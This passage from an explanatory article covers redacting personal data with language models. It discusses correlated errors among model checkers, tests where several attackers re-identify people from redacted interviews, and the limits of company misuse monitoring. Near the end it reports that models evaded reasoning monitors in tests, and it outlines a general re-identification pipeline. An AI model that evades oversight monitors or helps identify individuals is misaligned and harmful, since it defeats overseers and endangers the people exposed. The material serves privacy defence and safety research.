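The miss rates are invented, but 0.26 and 0.36 are average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured when pairs of models judged whether statements were true. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, such as Llama and Qwen, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Choosing a checker from another family made little difference. With one way of reading the verdicts, both models accepted 8.9% of the false statements when the models came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same one. With another, mixing families was slightly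 worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The results may differ for redaction, but the table shows why the models' accuracy can matter more than their variety.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, particularly if they came from the same company.

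Adding judges has limited value for the same reason. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that nine leading models together provide only about as much information as two independent votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of automated grader and found that their errors were correlated too. Even when they reasoned at length, the language models also made nearly all of one such grader's confident mistakes.

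None of these studies tested redaction, but while training their small anonymizer, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh saw that it and its built-in attacker could miss the same clues. One version learned to disguise clues from that attacker, and an outside model, GLM-5, still recovered 43.0% of the personal details from its rewrites of the harder texts. The finished version learned to delete the clues instead, and GLM-5 recovered 37.7%. On easier texts, the gap was under two points. The disguised texts also kept more of the original meaning, so lighter editing may explain part of the difference. The researchers repeated their main comparison with two other evaluators to check that the result didn't depend on one. The scores changed, but their model beat the previous best small anonymizer every time.

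Testing redacted text with several attackers that took no part in the redaction can show how much a result depends on the choice of checker. Li and colleagues ran three attackers on the same 954 transcripts, made by redacting 53 interviews in 18 ways. GPT-5.4-mini made 215 identifications, GPT-5.1 made 152 and Gemini 3 Flash made 113. A publisher who tested only with Gemini would have found about half as many identifications as one who used GPT-5.4-mini. Li and colleagues add that surviving all three attackers doesn't establish protection against future models.

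Giving the checker different information probably helps more than choosing a checker from a different brand. AURA improved mainly because a search agent looked for clues on the web and added them to the list. The arbitrator that Duan and colleagues added to the loop could reject false alarms, but it received only the clues that the attacking model had reported, so it couldn't catch any that model had missed.

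The redactor should also ask the checker who the person is, instead of whether the text looks safe. Clio's auditor approved descriptions that revealed patients' diagnoses because they contained no names. If the checker correctly answers "Helen Marsh", the text is unsafe, and the redactor can verify this without trusting the checker's judgement.

### What companies can see

The companies that run the most widely used models can watch for people who use them to identify others. Lermen and colleagues think such monitoring and better refusals might help somewhat, but they doubt that companies can block these attacks. Their own attack summarizes profiles, compares texts and ranks candidates, and each step looks like ordinary work, such as a recruiter might do.

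This makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company handles a million requests to look somebody up, and 100 of them are attacks. A monitor that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests would flag 10,089 requests, only 90 of them attacks. Staff would have to read more than a hundred flagged conversations, on average, to find one attack, and many of those conversations would contain private information about innocent users.

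Monitoring should work better against somebody who attacks thousands of people from one account, because the repetition makes them easier to detect. It is much weaker against a person looking for one former partner, and it can't cover open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Lermen and colleagues also suggest that websites limit bulk downloads and detect automated copying, which would make large attacks harder whichever model the attacker uses.

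Companies look for misuse, as Anthropic does with Clio. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes monitors that read a model's reasoning. These monitors mainly guard against models that break rules, but the same approach could catch cases where a name appears in the reasoning but not in the answer.

OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade these monitors, mostly in tests where they were instructed to. OpenAI has seen no sign of models hiding their reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, it found Astra less likely to break safety and security restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It is still investigating what the evasion means for monitoring as its models improve.

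Wen and Li propose that before companies release a new model, they measure how well it can identify people. That would be especially useful for open-weight models, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies that others have already downloaded. A company could also give universities and hospitals verified accounts to test whether people can be identified in their own texts, so that its monitors don't block those trying to protect somebody like Helen.
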